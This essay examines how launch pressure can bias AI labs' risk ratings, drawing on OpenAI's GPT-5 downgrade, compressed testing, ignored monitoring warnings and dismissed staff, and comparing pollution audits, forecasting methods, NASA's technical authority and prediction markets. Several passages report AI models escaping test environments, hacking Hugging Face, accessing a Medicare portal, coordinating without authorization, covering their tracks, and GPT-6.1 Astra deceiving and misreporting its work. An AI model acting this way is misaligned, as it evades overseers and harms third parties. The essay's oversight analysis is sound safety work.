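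The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had lowered an internal risk rating for GPT-5. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes and some got step-by-step*, OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, and OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. The summary doesn't specify which of the GPT-5 models this concerned or explain the change.

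On 12 November, OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that it was continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High in biology, as it had done for GPT-5 "at launch". So it still applied the rating to its newest models, although the words "at launch" leave open whether GPT-5 itself still had it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model (the fast kind) to be treated as High in cybersecurity and biology. If no earlier Instant model counted as High in biology, the autumn change may have applied only to the fast models. But OpenAI may also have meant that it was the first to be High in both categories at once, so this is a guess.

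OpenAI's statements to the Journal, as recounted in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), do not explain why the rating was lowered. The company said that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, evaluates them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It had banned the users in question, and said it contacts law enforcement when a threat seems credible.

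### An honest downgrade would look the same

A precautionary rating should often come down later. Suppose OpenAI's policy was to treat any model with more than a 10% chance of meeting the threshold as High, and in August it put GPT-5's chance at 30%. A model with a 30% chance would turn out to be below the threshold seven times out of ten. If further tests lowered the estimate to 5%, OpenAI would be right to lower the rating.

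Now suppose that no new evidence came in, but managers decided that a High rating required a better than even chance. The estimate would stay at 30%, and the rating would fall in this case too. Either way, outsiders would see a model rated High in August and lower by winter. But in the second case, the burden of proof would have shifted to the people who wanted caution, as it did on the evening before the Challenger launch.

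The problem answers are the only evidence from the intervening months that we know much about. According to Pearl, experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate. The answers are limited evidence about the rating, because the rating concerns what a model could do without safeguards, while the answers show that some requests got past them. OpenAI also said most of the requests concerned poisons, and an accurate answer about a poison may add little to what a library offers. Still, safeguards that let some requests through are a reason to keep a precaution in place.

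The Decoder reports that executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. This concern is legitimate and may have been a motive for lowering the rating, but the summary doesn't connect the two. Without knowing OpenAI's reasons, we can't tell whether the company was correcting an overcautious rating or giving in to pressure.

### What a short test can find

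A launch date can lower a risk estimate even if nobody changes the rating, because staff have less time to find anything alarming. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

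In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days for checks that had once taken months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that testers need two months on average to discover the danger, with an equal chance of discovering it on any given day. There are no false alarms. The value of a clean result then depends heavily on how long the test lasted:

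| Length of testing | Chance of catching a dangerous model | Honest estimate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 11% | 9.0% |
| Two months | 63% | 3.9% |
| Six months | 95% | 0.6% |

After a week of testing that finds no problems, honest staff should lower their risk estimate only from 10% to 9%. Drift occurs if the company treats that week as if it were six months of testing. This is an easy mistake to make, because "we tested it and found nothing" would be true after either period.

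If software now did in a week what used to take testers six months, OpenAI's shorter tests could be as good as the old ones and the bottom row of the table would apply, but it is hard to automate a search for problems that nobody has thought of yet. The pressure on testing time also seems to have grown. When OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, research chief Mark Chen said that "release cycles have come down greatly" and that the company faced bigger coordination challenges around safety than ever, according to Gizmodo.

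### The two employees who asked for better monitoring

Some months before the incidents of summer 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests meant to measure their abilities and secure them. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

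In July, OpenAI's models escaped from their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder describes the hack as undetected, which seems to support the warning, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether the monitoring the employees wanted would have caught it.

The executives turned down a proposal that could have revealed more problems, but they didn't change any estimate, at least in the emails that the newspaper described. An organization that doesn't monitor its tests closely will find fewer problems, and its staff can then honestly report that they found few. In a related case, Anthropic's risk rating was too low in February 2026 because its filters were off on some platforms. Its assessors seem not to have known this, whereas OpenAI's executives had received a warning.

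OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its research. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's report. According to the same summary, Google, Meta and Anthropic had disclosed similar escapes, so OpenAI's hurry can't fully explain such incidents.

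Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people who said that employees had raised concerns about protecting company secrets with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. These complaints were about spies and leaks rather than risk ratings, but they make it less likely that the answer about release dates was a one-off.

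### Requirements that depend on competitors

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had said that it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could release a model with "high" risk if suitable safeguards were in place. OpenAI also wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

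A serious argument for such a clause is that once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, withholding a second one prevents less harm, and the careful company loses customers and influence. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its rules in February 2026. When OpenAI announced the clause, it said it would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

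Even so, OpenAI would be the one to judge whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, while wanting to release its own model. A model that was too dangerous to release could become acceptable within days because a competitor had launched one, even if OpenAI's assessors estimated every risk honestly. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, called the change part of a race to the bottom.

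The rewrite also removed a category: OpenAI would no longer assess before release whether its models could persuade or manipulate people on a large scale. It said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used the models instead. The American command in Saigon also left out a category in 1967, when it lowered its estimate of enemy strength largely by excluding irregular forces. A safety researcher at another organization defended OpenAI's decision, telling Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than a weapons risk. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, agreed that publishing the framework was useful, but thought it would be troubling if companies dropped risks from their rules just as their models came closer to posing them.

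Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed to a less conspicuous change in the framework, which no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use). He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the document.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the training pauses

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was supposed to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and to handle harder tasks with less human help. In tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less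 lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorized and on reporting its work to them.

This is strong evidence that unwelcome test results can stop a release at OpenAI. The company had a planned date and a finished model that was better in some respects. Jain's words suggest that the model narrowly failed, so managers could have tried to turn the result into a pass by calling the tests too strict or asking for another round. Thiokol's managers had needed only half an hour to find an old test that supported a launch.

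OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It later introduced written safety cases and reviews at each stage of a model's development.

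OpenAI lost research time to the pauses, so they were more than symbolic. But they may not have delayed any product. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the first pause. The second pause followed a new incident, which suggests that the first had not fixed the problem of containing models.

### Why the bad result prevailed this time

The most obvious difference between September 2026 and the earlier cases is that OpenAI's models had just caused a public scandal. When the two employees wrote their emails, the danger they described had not yet caused any public embarrassment. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents (models that act by themselves over long periods) had gained access to Australia's Medicare portal, and in July its agents had hacked Hugging Face. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the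 agents had also communicated with each other without authorization and tried to cover their tracks. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July calling for a way to slow development. GPT-6.1 Astra had weaknesses similar to those behind the scandal, and another incident would have been very hard to explain.

The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier to act on, because testers could show that it was more deceptive than the model it would replace. In 2025, the question about GPT-5 was whether it could help a hypothetical novice do something that nobody could safely test in full. The warning about monitoring was even harder to support with results, because the employees were complaining that the company wasn't collecting enough of them.

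Jain's explanation also meant that the model had to meet a standard, and that the safety staff, unlike Thiokol's engineers, did not have to prove that going ahead would lead to harm.

OpenAI also gave up relatively little by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, so customers already had a recent model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the delay was probably about a month and a half. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a worse product, so the safety staff and the sales staff shared some reasons to hold it back. Ordinary customers would have less reason to be annoyed by a model that gives too much help with biology.

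One cancellation isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered most. The scandal probably mattered a lot, since the training pauses came in the same few weeks and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. A better test of OpenAI's procedures would be how it responds to a poor result for a commercially important model in a year without incidents.

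The public record is also a poor sample of OpenAI's decisions. The cases we know about reached newspapers because they were dramatic or because somebody was unhappy. If safety staff had persuaded a manager to delay a model by three weeks, probably nobody would have called a reporter. We would be just as unlikely to hear about warnings that employees decided not to send.

### Departures and dismissals

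OpenAI's safety teams were also losing leaders and being reorganized. Gizmodo lists several departures since 2024 and two teams that OpenAI disbanded, the second in February 2026. When Heidecke left, Jain took over his job on an interim basis, under a vice president who also led alignment research. In August OpenAI reportedly also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed models under the framework. Reorganizing assessors can spread their expertise, but it can also put them under managers responsible for a launch. Gizmodo acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI had cut back its safety procedures to speed up releases.

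David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushes from one release to the next without allowing enough time for caution, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought that fixing problems as they appear would not work once AI agents can act by themselves. He wanted AI companies to become more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

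Robinson's view matters because he worked on the documents OpenAI used to justify its releases to the public. But his complaint, as The News International summarizes it, is about culture and doesn't include a case of a manager changing a rating. He also published it days after OpenAI had cancelled a launch, while people were still asking what it would do next.

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the hack. Balesni and Korbak say the company objected to how they communicated with outside safety organizations. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for her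 work and couldn't get the IT department to disconnect it. All three call the stated reasons pretexts.

OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. The company said it agreed with their safety recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluation. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

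A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material, and NPR's account doesn't establish whether these three did. Even if they did, an employee with doubts about the next model may now hesitate to discuss them with METR, especially if nobody has explained which conversations are allowed. The EPA scientists could take their complaints to an Inspector General, who made the agency prove its reasons for some decisions. OpenAI and its former employees have argued mostly through posts on X and statements to reporters.

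## Safeguards that have been tested outside AI

The assessors at the EPA and OpenAI worked for managers who had reasons to want a particular answer. Pollution regulators, transport ministries, NASA and several large companies have tried to make estimates less dependent on such managers. Some of these attempts produced enough data to judge whether they worked, and the best evidence comes from factories in western India.

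### Paying pollution auditors from a common fund

Since 1996, many heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke, and send the readings to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence, and nobody could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. An audit should have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile factory, but factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

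Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their two-year trial covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
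- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated readings at factories under the old rules. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors there had put 7% of factories over the legal limit, while the engineers put 59% over it. The auditors had a strong preference for values slightly below the limit:

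| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules reduced these false readings by about 80%.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose. This difference in average pollution also depends partly on a few very high readings at factories under the old rules, and capping the top 0.5% of readings shrinks it to 0.14 standard deviations.

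Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest auditors.

It is harder to say which of the changes mattered, because every factory under the new rules got all of them and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The changes also depend on each other. Without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract customers, even if engineers occasionally checked the readings. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work.

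When the bonus began, reported pollution at the factories under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, a hint that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the researchers did not randomize its timing, so something else that changed that season may have caused the rise. The bonus also seems too small to explain the honesty alone. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while inaccurate readings could reduce the pay by at most 17,500. Inventing the numbers still paid better in the short run, so auditors probably also feared losing their licence or their place in the scheme.

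The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Some false reporting also continued under the new rules, as the table shows. A more basic limit is that checking works well for pollution because a second engineer can sample the same pipe ten days later. Nobody can measure the probability that a space shuttle will explode in this way, so a second assessor can only give another opinion, and two honest assessors may disagree.

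In every other audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, whatever the industry, the audited company hired its own auditor. Cost does not explain why the reform is so rare. They tentatively estimate that it costs about $1,300 per factory and brings $7,300 in benefits.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting checks a planner's cost estimate against similar finished projects, since the planned project does not exist yet and cannot be inspected the way auditors could inspect a factory's chimney. The forecaster chooses a set of these finished projects, works out how far each ended above or below its estimate, and adds a corresponding percentage, called an uplift, to the new estimate. Budzier explains in *Challenges, Causes, Cures* that the size of the uplift depends on how much risk of an overrun the project's funders will accept.

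Suppose a city's planners estimate that a tram line will cost 500 million. Ten similar lines ended at −5%, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 45%, 60% and 110% relative to their estimates. If the council accepts a 50% chance of an overrun, it needs an uplift that would have been enough for five of the ten lines, which is 20%. If it wants more certainty, it has to budget more:

| Accepted chance of an overrun | Past lines the uplift would have covered | Uplift | Budget |
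|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 20% | 600 million |
| 20% | 8 of 10 | 45% | 725 million |
| 10% | 9 of 10 | 60% | 800 million |

The uplift corrects for the amount by which past estimates were too low, whether the cause was optimism, lying or the selection of projects that looked cheap. The council therefore doesn't need to know what will go wrong on its own line, or whether the planners are sincere. This is a big advantage, because researchers have long argued about which of these causes matters most.

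But the method can't stop people from lowering the inputs. Planners who know that the council will add 45% can submit an estimate of 345 million, and the budget will still come out at 500 million. They can also argue that the two worst lines were special cases. Without them, an uplift of 35% covers at least 80% of the remaining lines, and the budget falls by 50 million. Such arguments are sometimes right, which makes them hard to guard against. NASA's officials made a similar argument when they refused to compare the shuttle with unmanned rockets.

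Britain's transport department was an early adopter of reference class forecasting. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) compared British results with American ones. British projects that used the method beat their targeted probability of finishing within budget by 12%, while American projects fell short of theirs by 17%. Park concludes that the method notably improved British estimates.

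This is encouraging, but a department can beat its target and still forecast inaccurately. If it accepts a 20% chance of an overrun, about 20% of its projects should overrun. If far fewer do, its uplifts are too large and tie up money that could have paid for something else. The British forecasts were still off, though by less and in the safer direction. The two countries also differ in how they choose projects and write contracts, so the forecasting method may not explain the whole gap. The same British department is responsible for HS2, so adopting the method doesn't rule out a very large overrun.

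A generous budget also tends to get spent. If the tram line could have cost 600 million but the council has announced 725 million, contractors will ask for more and city staff will propose nicer stations. The project then finishes within its budget and looks like a success for the method, although it cost 125 million more than it needed to. Some forecasters told Martin Wachs in the 1980s that they kept estimates low to prevent this. A more honest remedy is to give the project manager 600 million and have someone else hold the remaining 125 million, releasing it only for costs the manager can justify.

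An uplift that is right on average will still be wrong for most individual projects, as with the Waterloo students who corrected for their past lateness. A council building its only tram line benefits mainly from knowing beforehand how large the overrun could be.

### NASA's technical authority and the Starliner flight

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements, decide on every request to waive them, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. In 1985, by contrast, the manager of the shuttle's boosters had himself waived a launch constraint on them for six flights in a row.

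NASA eventually gave the job to separate chains of officials for engineering, safety and health, who are funded independently of the programs they oversee. It also adopted a formal procedure for dissent. If someone disagrees with a decision and can't settle it with the manager, the two sides can take it to the next level up and, if necessary, up to NASA's Administrator.

This system was seriously tested in June 2024, when five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the International Space Station. The capsule was carrying two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on a planned eight-day trip. It could no longer move forward, and it docked only after the team got four of the thrusters working again. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in it.

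NASA says it commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025, which finished that November. The investigators interviewed 66 people, and NASA published their 312-page report in February 2026. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes a passage from the report about the weeks when the capsule was docked. The leaders of NASA's commercial crew program and of Boeing's team kept signalling that they were ready to bring the crew back in Starliner. NASA's technical authorities felt that these leaders undervalued or ignored their input, and it took "governance intervention" to get more data analyzed before the final decision. One person recalled colleagues asking why they should bother, since "He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

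The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some of those interviewed also felt NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Thiokol's vice president for engineering described the same reversal nearly 40 years earlier, after the Challenger accident.

This time the people who wanted caution prevailed. NASA brought Starliner back without a crew, and another thruster failed during the return. If the last backup thruster for that direction had failed too, anyone aboard would have died. The astronauts came home in March 2025 on a SpaceX Dragon.

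The technical authorities probably helped, since without them nobody might have had the standing to demand more analysis. But they needed support from more senior people, and discussions also improved after Boeing replaced some key people. NASA also had an unusually good alternative, because the astronauts could wait on the station for another spacecraft. A shuttle crew usually had no other way home, and investigators heard that several of the managers had a background in shuttle operations and may have assumed that accepting the risk was the only real option.

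The system did much worse before the launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their approved limits. Although the technical authorities were already in place, NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", in the investigators' words, and went ahead with the launch.

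This happened partly because NASA had deliberately taken a "hands-off approach" to the program in its early years, which left the agency without enough data about the capsule. An engineer's independence is of little use without data such as thruster temperatures. The program's commitment to having two companies that could fly astronauts also made people more willing to accept risk. NASA's Administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that witnesses routinely believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched.

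The program remained under schedule pressure. In the five years before the crewed flight, it spent 41 months, about two thirds of the time, within six months of a planned launch date, The Space Review reports. In July 2026 NASA's inspector general also blamed unrealistic schedules, along with overconfidence and NASA's limited knowledge of the capsule, according to Lenta.ru's *Отчет о Starliner указал на проблемы Boeing* (2026).

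Most of this evidence comes from people's memories of a bitter argument, and Isaacman was criticizing decisions made under an earlier Administrator, which is easier than criticizing his own. But NASA's outside safety panel also found problems. Panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, said NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" soon after the docking, because this would have made it much clearer who would decide about the crew's return. NASA did not declare either until February 2026, about 20 months later. According to NASA, the panel's annual report for 2025 lists technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges and recommends that NASA require timely declarations.

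NASA has since become more patient. It has said that no crew will fly on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes, and astronauts will not fly on it again before 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

### Company prediction markets

Several companies have let employees bet on the company's own sales, launch dates and similar questions. Suppose a certificate pays £1 if a product launches by 30 June, and employees are trading it at 70p, which implies a 70% chance. An engineer who thinks the chance is only 40% can sell certificates at that price and expect to gain an average of 30p on each. Selling pushes the price down toward the engineer's estimate. If trading is anonymous, the engineer doesn't have to tell a manager that the official date is unrealistic.

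The engineer also profits from being right, whoever disagrees. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, by contrast, workers earn more by agreeing with the manager.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and the conglomerate Koch Industries, and found that they improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts. In theory such markets could easily fail, because few people trade, the prizes are small, and some traders may want to influence the price. The largest improvement was a 25% reduction in mean squared error, a measure that penalizes big misses heavily. If the experts typically missed by 10%, the market would have missed by about 8.7%.

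Employees trading in Google's internal prediction markets were still too optimistic. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new employees tended to take the optimistic side of trades, and that the bias was significantly stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. This happened without any need for pressure from managers. People sitting within a few feet of each other also tended to trade alike, so there may have been far fewer independent opinions than traders. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that such biases generally shrank over time, partly because experienced traders bet against them.

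A market can't correct a mistake that all its traders share. If they have all seen the same official launch date, it may anchor them, just as a client's number anchored the software estimators.

Companies have tended not to keep their internal prediction markets. When the economist Alex Tabarrok summarized the research in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted prediction markets, replied that this depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued them (recounted on the blog Information Transfer Economics, 2015). Managers may have decided the forecasts weren't worth the trouble, or they may have disliked a public price that contradicted their plans. Google did start a new internal market some years later, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland,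 2021).

Paying for accuracy works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a company fines forecasters £1,000 times the squared difference between their probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who reports q when the true probability is p then loses, on average, an extra

£1,000 × (q − p)²

compared with someone who reports p. Claiming a 70% chance of an on-time launch when the true chance is 40% costs £90. Claiming a 0.1% chance of disaster when the true chance is 1% costs about 8p, although the risk is ten times higher than reported. Any manager can offer more than that for a reassuring answer. Other formulas punish understated risks harder, but most of the penalty still arrives only if the disaster happens, and by then the company may be in no position to collect it.

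### Ranking the evidence

The Gujarat trial provides by far the strongest evidence. The researchers assigned the new rules at random, independent engineers measured the actual pollution, and the factories then polluted less. But this was a single trial of one package of rules, in an industry where the correct answer can be found by testing a sample in a laboratory.

Company prediction markets come second. Traders and official forecasters were predicting the same events, so the traders' questions were no easier. But only three companies provided the data, and all three had chosen to try a market.

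Reference class forecasting is a close third. Its best evaluation compares two countries that differ in many other ways, and the experiment supporting its main idea used students doing an hour of homework. It might deserve second place for construction costs, where forecasters can learn from hundreds of past projects.

The evidence for NASA's technical authority is the weakest, because it comes mostly from case studies such as Starliner, and nobody knows what the same managers would have done without that authority. Yet it is the only one of the four safeguards designed specifically to prevent rare catastrophes. Researchers can check pollution readings, construction costs and launch dates within a few years, or perhaps a decade for a railway, but they can't count the accidents that cautious engineers prevented. Starliner landed safely without its crew, so the spacecraft's supporters can still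 argue that the astronauts would have survived.

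## Protecting risk assessments inside AI labs

An AI lab could adapt most of the ideas behind the Gujarat audits and NASA's technical authority. Suppose a lab has nearly finished a new model and wants to release it on 1 March. Its rules require extra safeguards, which would take two months to build, if there is more than a 15% chance that the model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Before the release, staff must estimate that chance, someone must write it down, managers must decide what to do about it, and outsiders may check the reasoning. Pressure to release on time can lower the estimate at any of these steps.

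### Asking for the first judgement

The lab should ask for estimates before anyone has announced the release date or said which rating the company hopes for. In the software experiments, telling people to ignore a client's number did little to reduce its influence, so Jørgensen and Grimstad advised not showing it to them at all. A lab can't fully copy this, because its staff talk to each other and know roughly when models come out. But it can still ask early and include people who don't work on the launch. The model may change afterward, so the lab has to keep the first estimates on file and ask again about the final version.

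After reviewing Anthropic's February survey of 16 employees, METR recommended changing the framing, asking more people and offering finer answer options. It also cited its own earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. (If someone is well calibrated, the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.) Even a good survey should therefore not settle a rating alone, and METR wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

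Suppose ten employees at our lab answer on a full probability scale and put the chance at 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40%. In Anthropic's survey, all ten would have ticked "below 50%". Their answers have a median of 5% and an average of 11%, and two people are well above the lab's 15% threshold. The lab should decide in advance which summary to use, because otherwise a manager can pick the median after seeing that it is lower.

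Answers should also be anonymous to management. Someone outside the launch team can keep the list of names and pass questions between managers and respondents. If some respondents seem to have misread a question, this intermediary should send a clearer version to everyone or to nobody, and keep both sets of answers. In a small team, though, colleagues can often guess who wrote a long comment. Anonymity also prevents managers from giving a virologist's answer more weight, unless the list also records each person's expertise.

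METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also recommended making more predictions about how models will perform. At our lab, the testers would write down beforehand the score they expect and what they would conclude from a much higher one. This would make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as "garbage", as a risk manager at JPMorgan did. Predictions help less with a completely new test, because nobody knows yet what a given score means.

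### Keeping every figure

The lab should keep every version of the estimate, with a date and a reason. Here is what its log might look like by mid-February:

| Date | Estimate | Who changed it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 20% | (first survey) | Staff judgement before testing |
| 26 January | 12% | Testers | The model failed a set of laboratory planning tasks |
| 9 February | 29% | Testers | With a search tool, the model passed most of the tasks |
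| 16 February | 12% | Launch managers | The search tool was unrealistic |

Anyone can check the January reduction. Suppose the testers had written beforehand that a dangerous model would fail the tasks 50% of the time and a harmless one 90% of the time. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and 10 of those would fail. Of the 80 harmless ones, 72 would fail. The estimate after a failure should be 10 in 82, or 12%. The testers also judged the February result three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. That triples the odds that the model is dangerous, from 10:72 to 30:72, which is a probability of 29%.

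On 16 February the managers offered an argument but no new test. Returning to 12% would be right only if it were certain that the search tool made the result worthless. If there is a 50% chance that the managers are right, the estimate should be halfway between 12% and 29%, or about 21%. That is above the 15% line, so the lab would have to build the extra safeguards and miss its release date.

If the lab recorded only the first and last figures, its log would show a fall from 20% to 12%, which the January test seems to justify. The log has to include the figures in between to show what happened. Over many assessments, the lab could also test whether its revisions average out to zero, as honest revisions should.

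Parts of such logs are already public. METR (2026) published its reviews of two dated versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences between the reviews. In the 2025 pilot, an earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report to address the criticism. Review should lead to this kind of improvement, and the public can see it because METR disclosed both sets of counts.

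OpenAI has been less willing to show how its documents changed. When METR reviewed the company's methods for assessing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, its post originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI asked it to remove this reference because OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential. The conclusions stayed the same. A company may have good reason to keep drafts private, but outsiders who can't compare them can't tell whether an estimate fell between versions.

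People will also be careful about what they write in a log that the company might have to publish or hand over in a lawsuit. Some will discuss the real reason on a call and enter a more acceptable one in the log. Letting only the board and the auditors read the log would help, though it wouldn't remove the temptation.

The log should include the published wording as well as the internal estimate, because the two can differ. In its public report of August 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private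 figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but readers couldn't tell how close that guess was to two.

### Scoring old estimates

A lab can learn sooner whether its risk estimates are too low if staff also forecast events smaller than catastrophes, such as whether a safety filter will fail for more than a week or whether a model will get around a network restriction before June. If staff give ten such events a 5% chance each and three happen, the lab would have good reason within a year to distrust its other low estimates. Three or more would happen only about 1% of the time if the 5% estimates were accurate and the events were independent. The lab would learn much less by waiting to see whether its catastrophe estimates come true.

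This works only if the lab notices and records incidents. Anthropic did not notice an eleven-month gap in its biological filters while it was happening, and corrected its February rating only afterward. In 2025 METR had advised the company to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because "we found no concerning incidents" is weak evidence if nobody looked hard.

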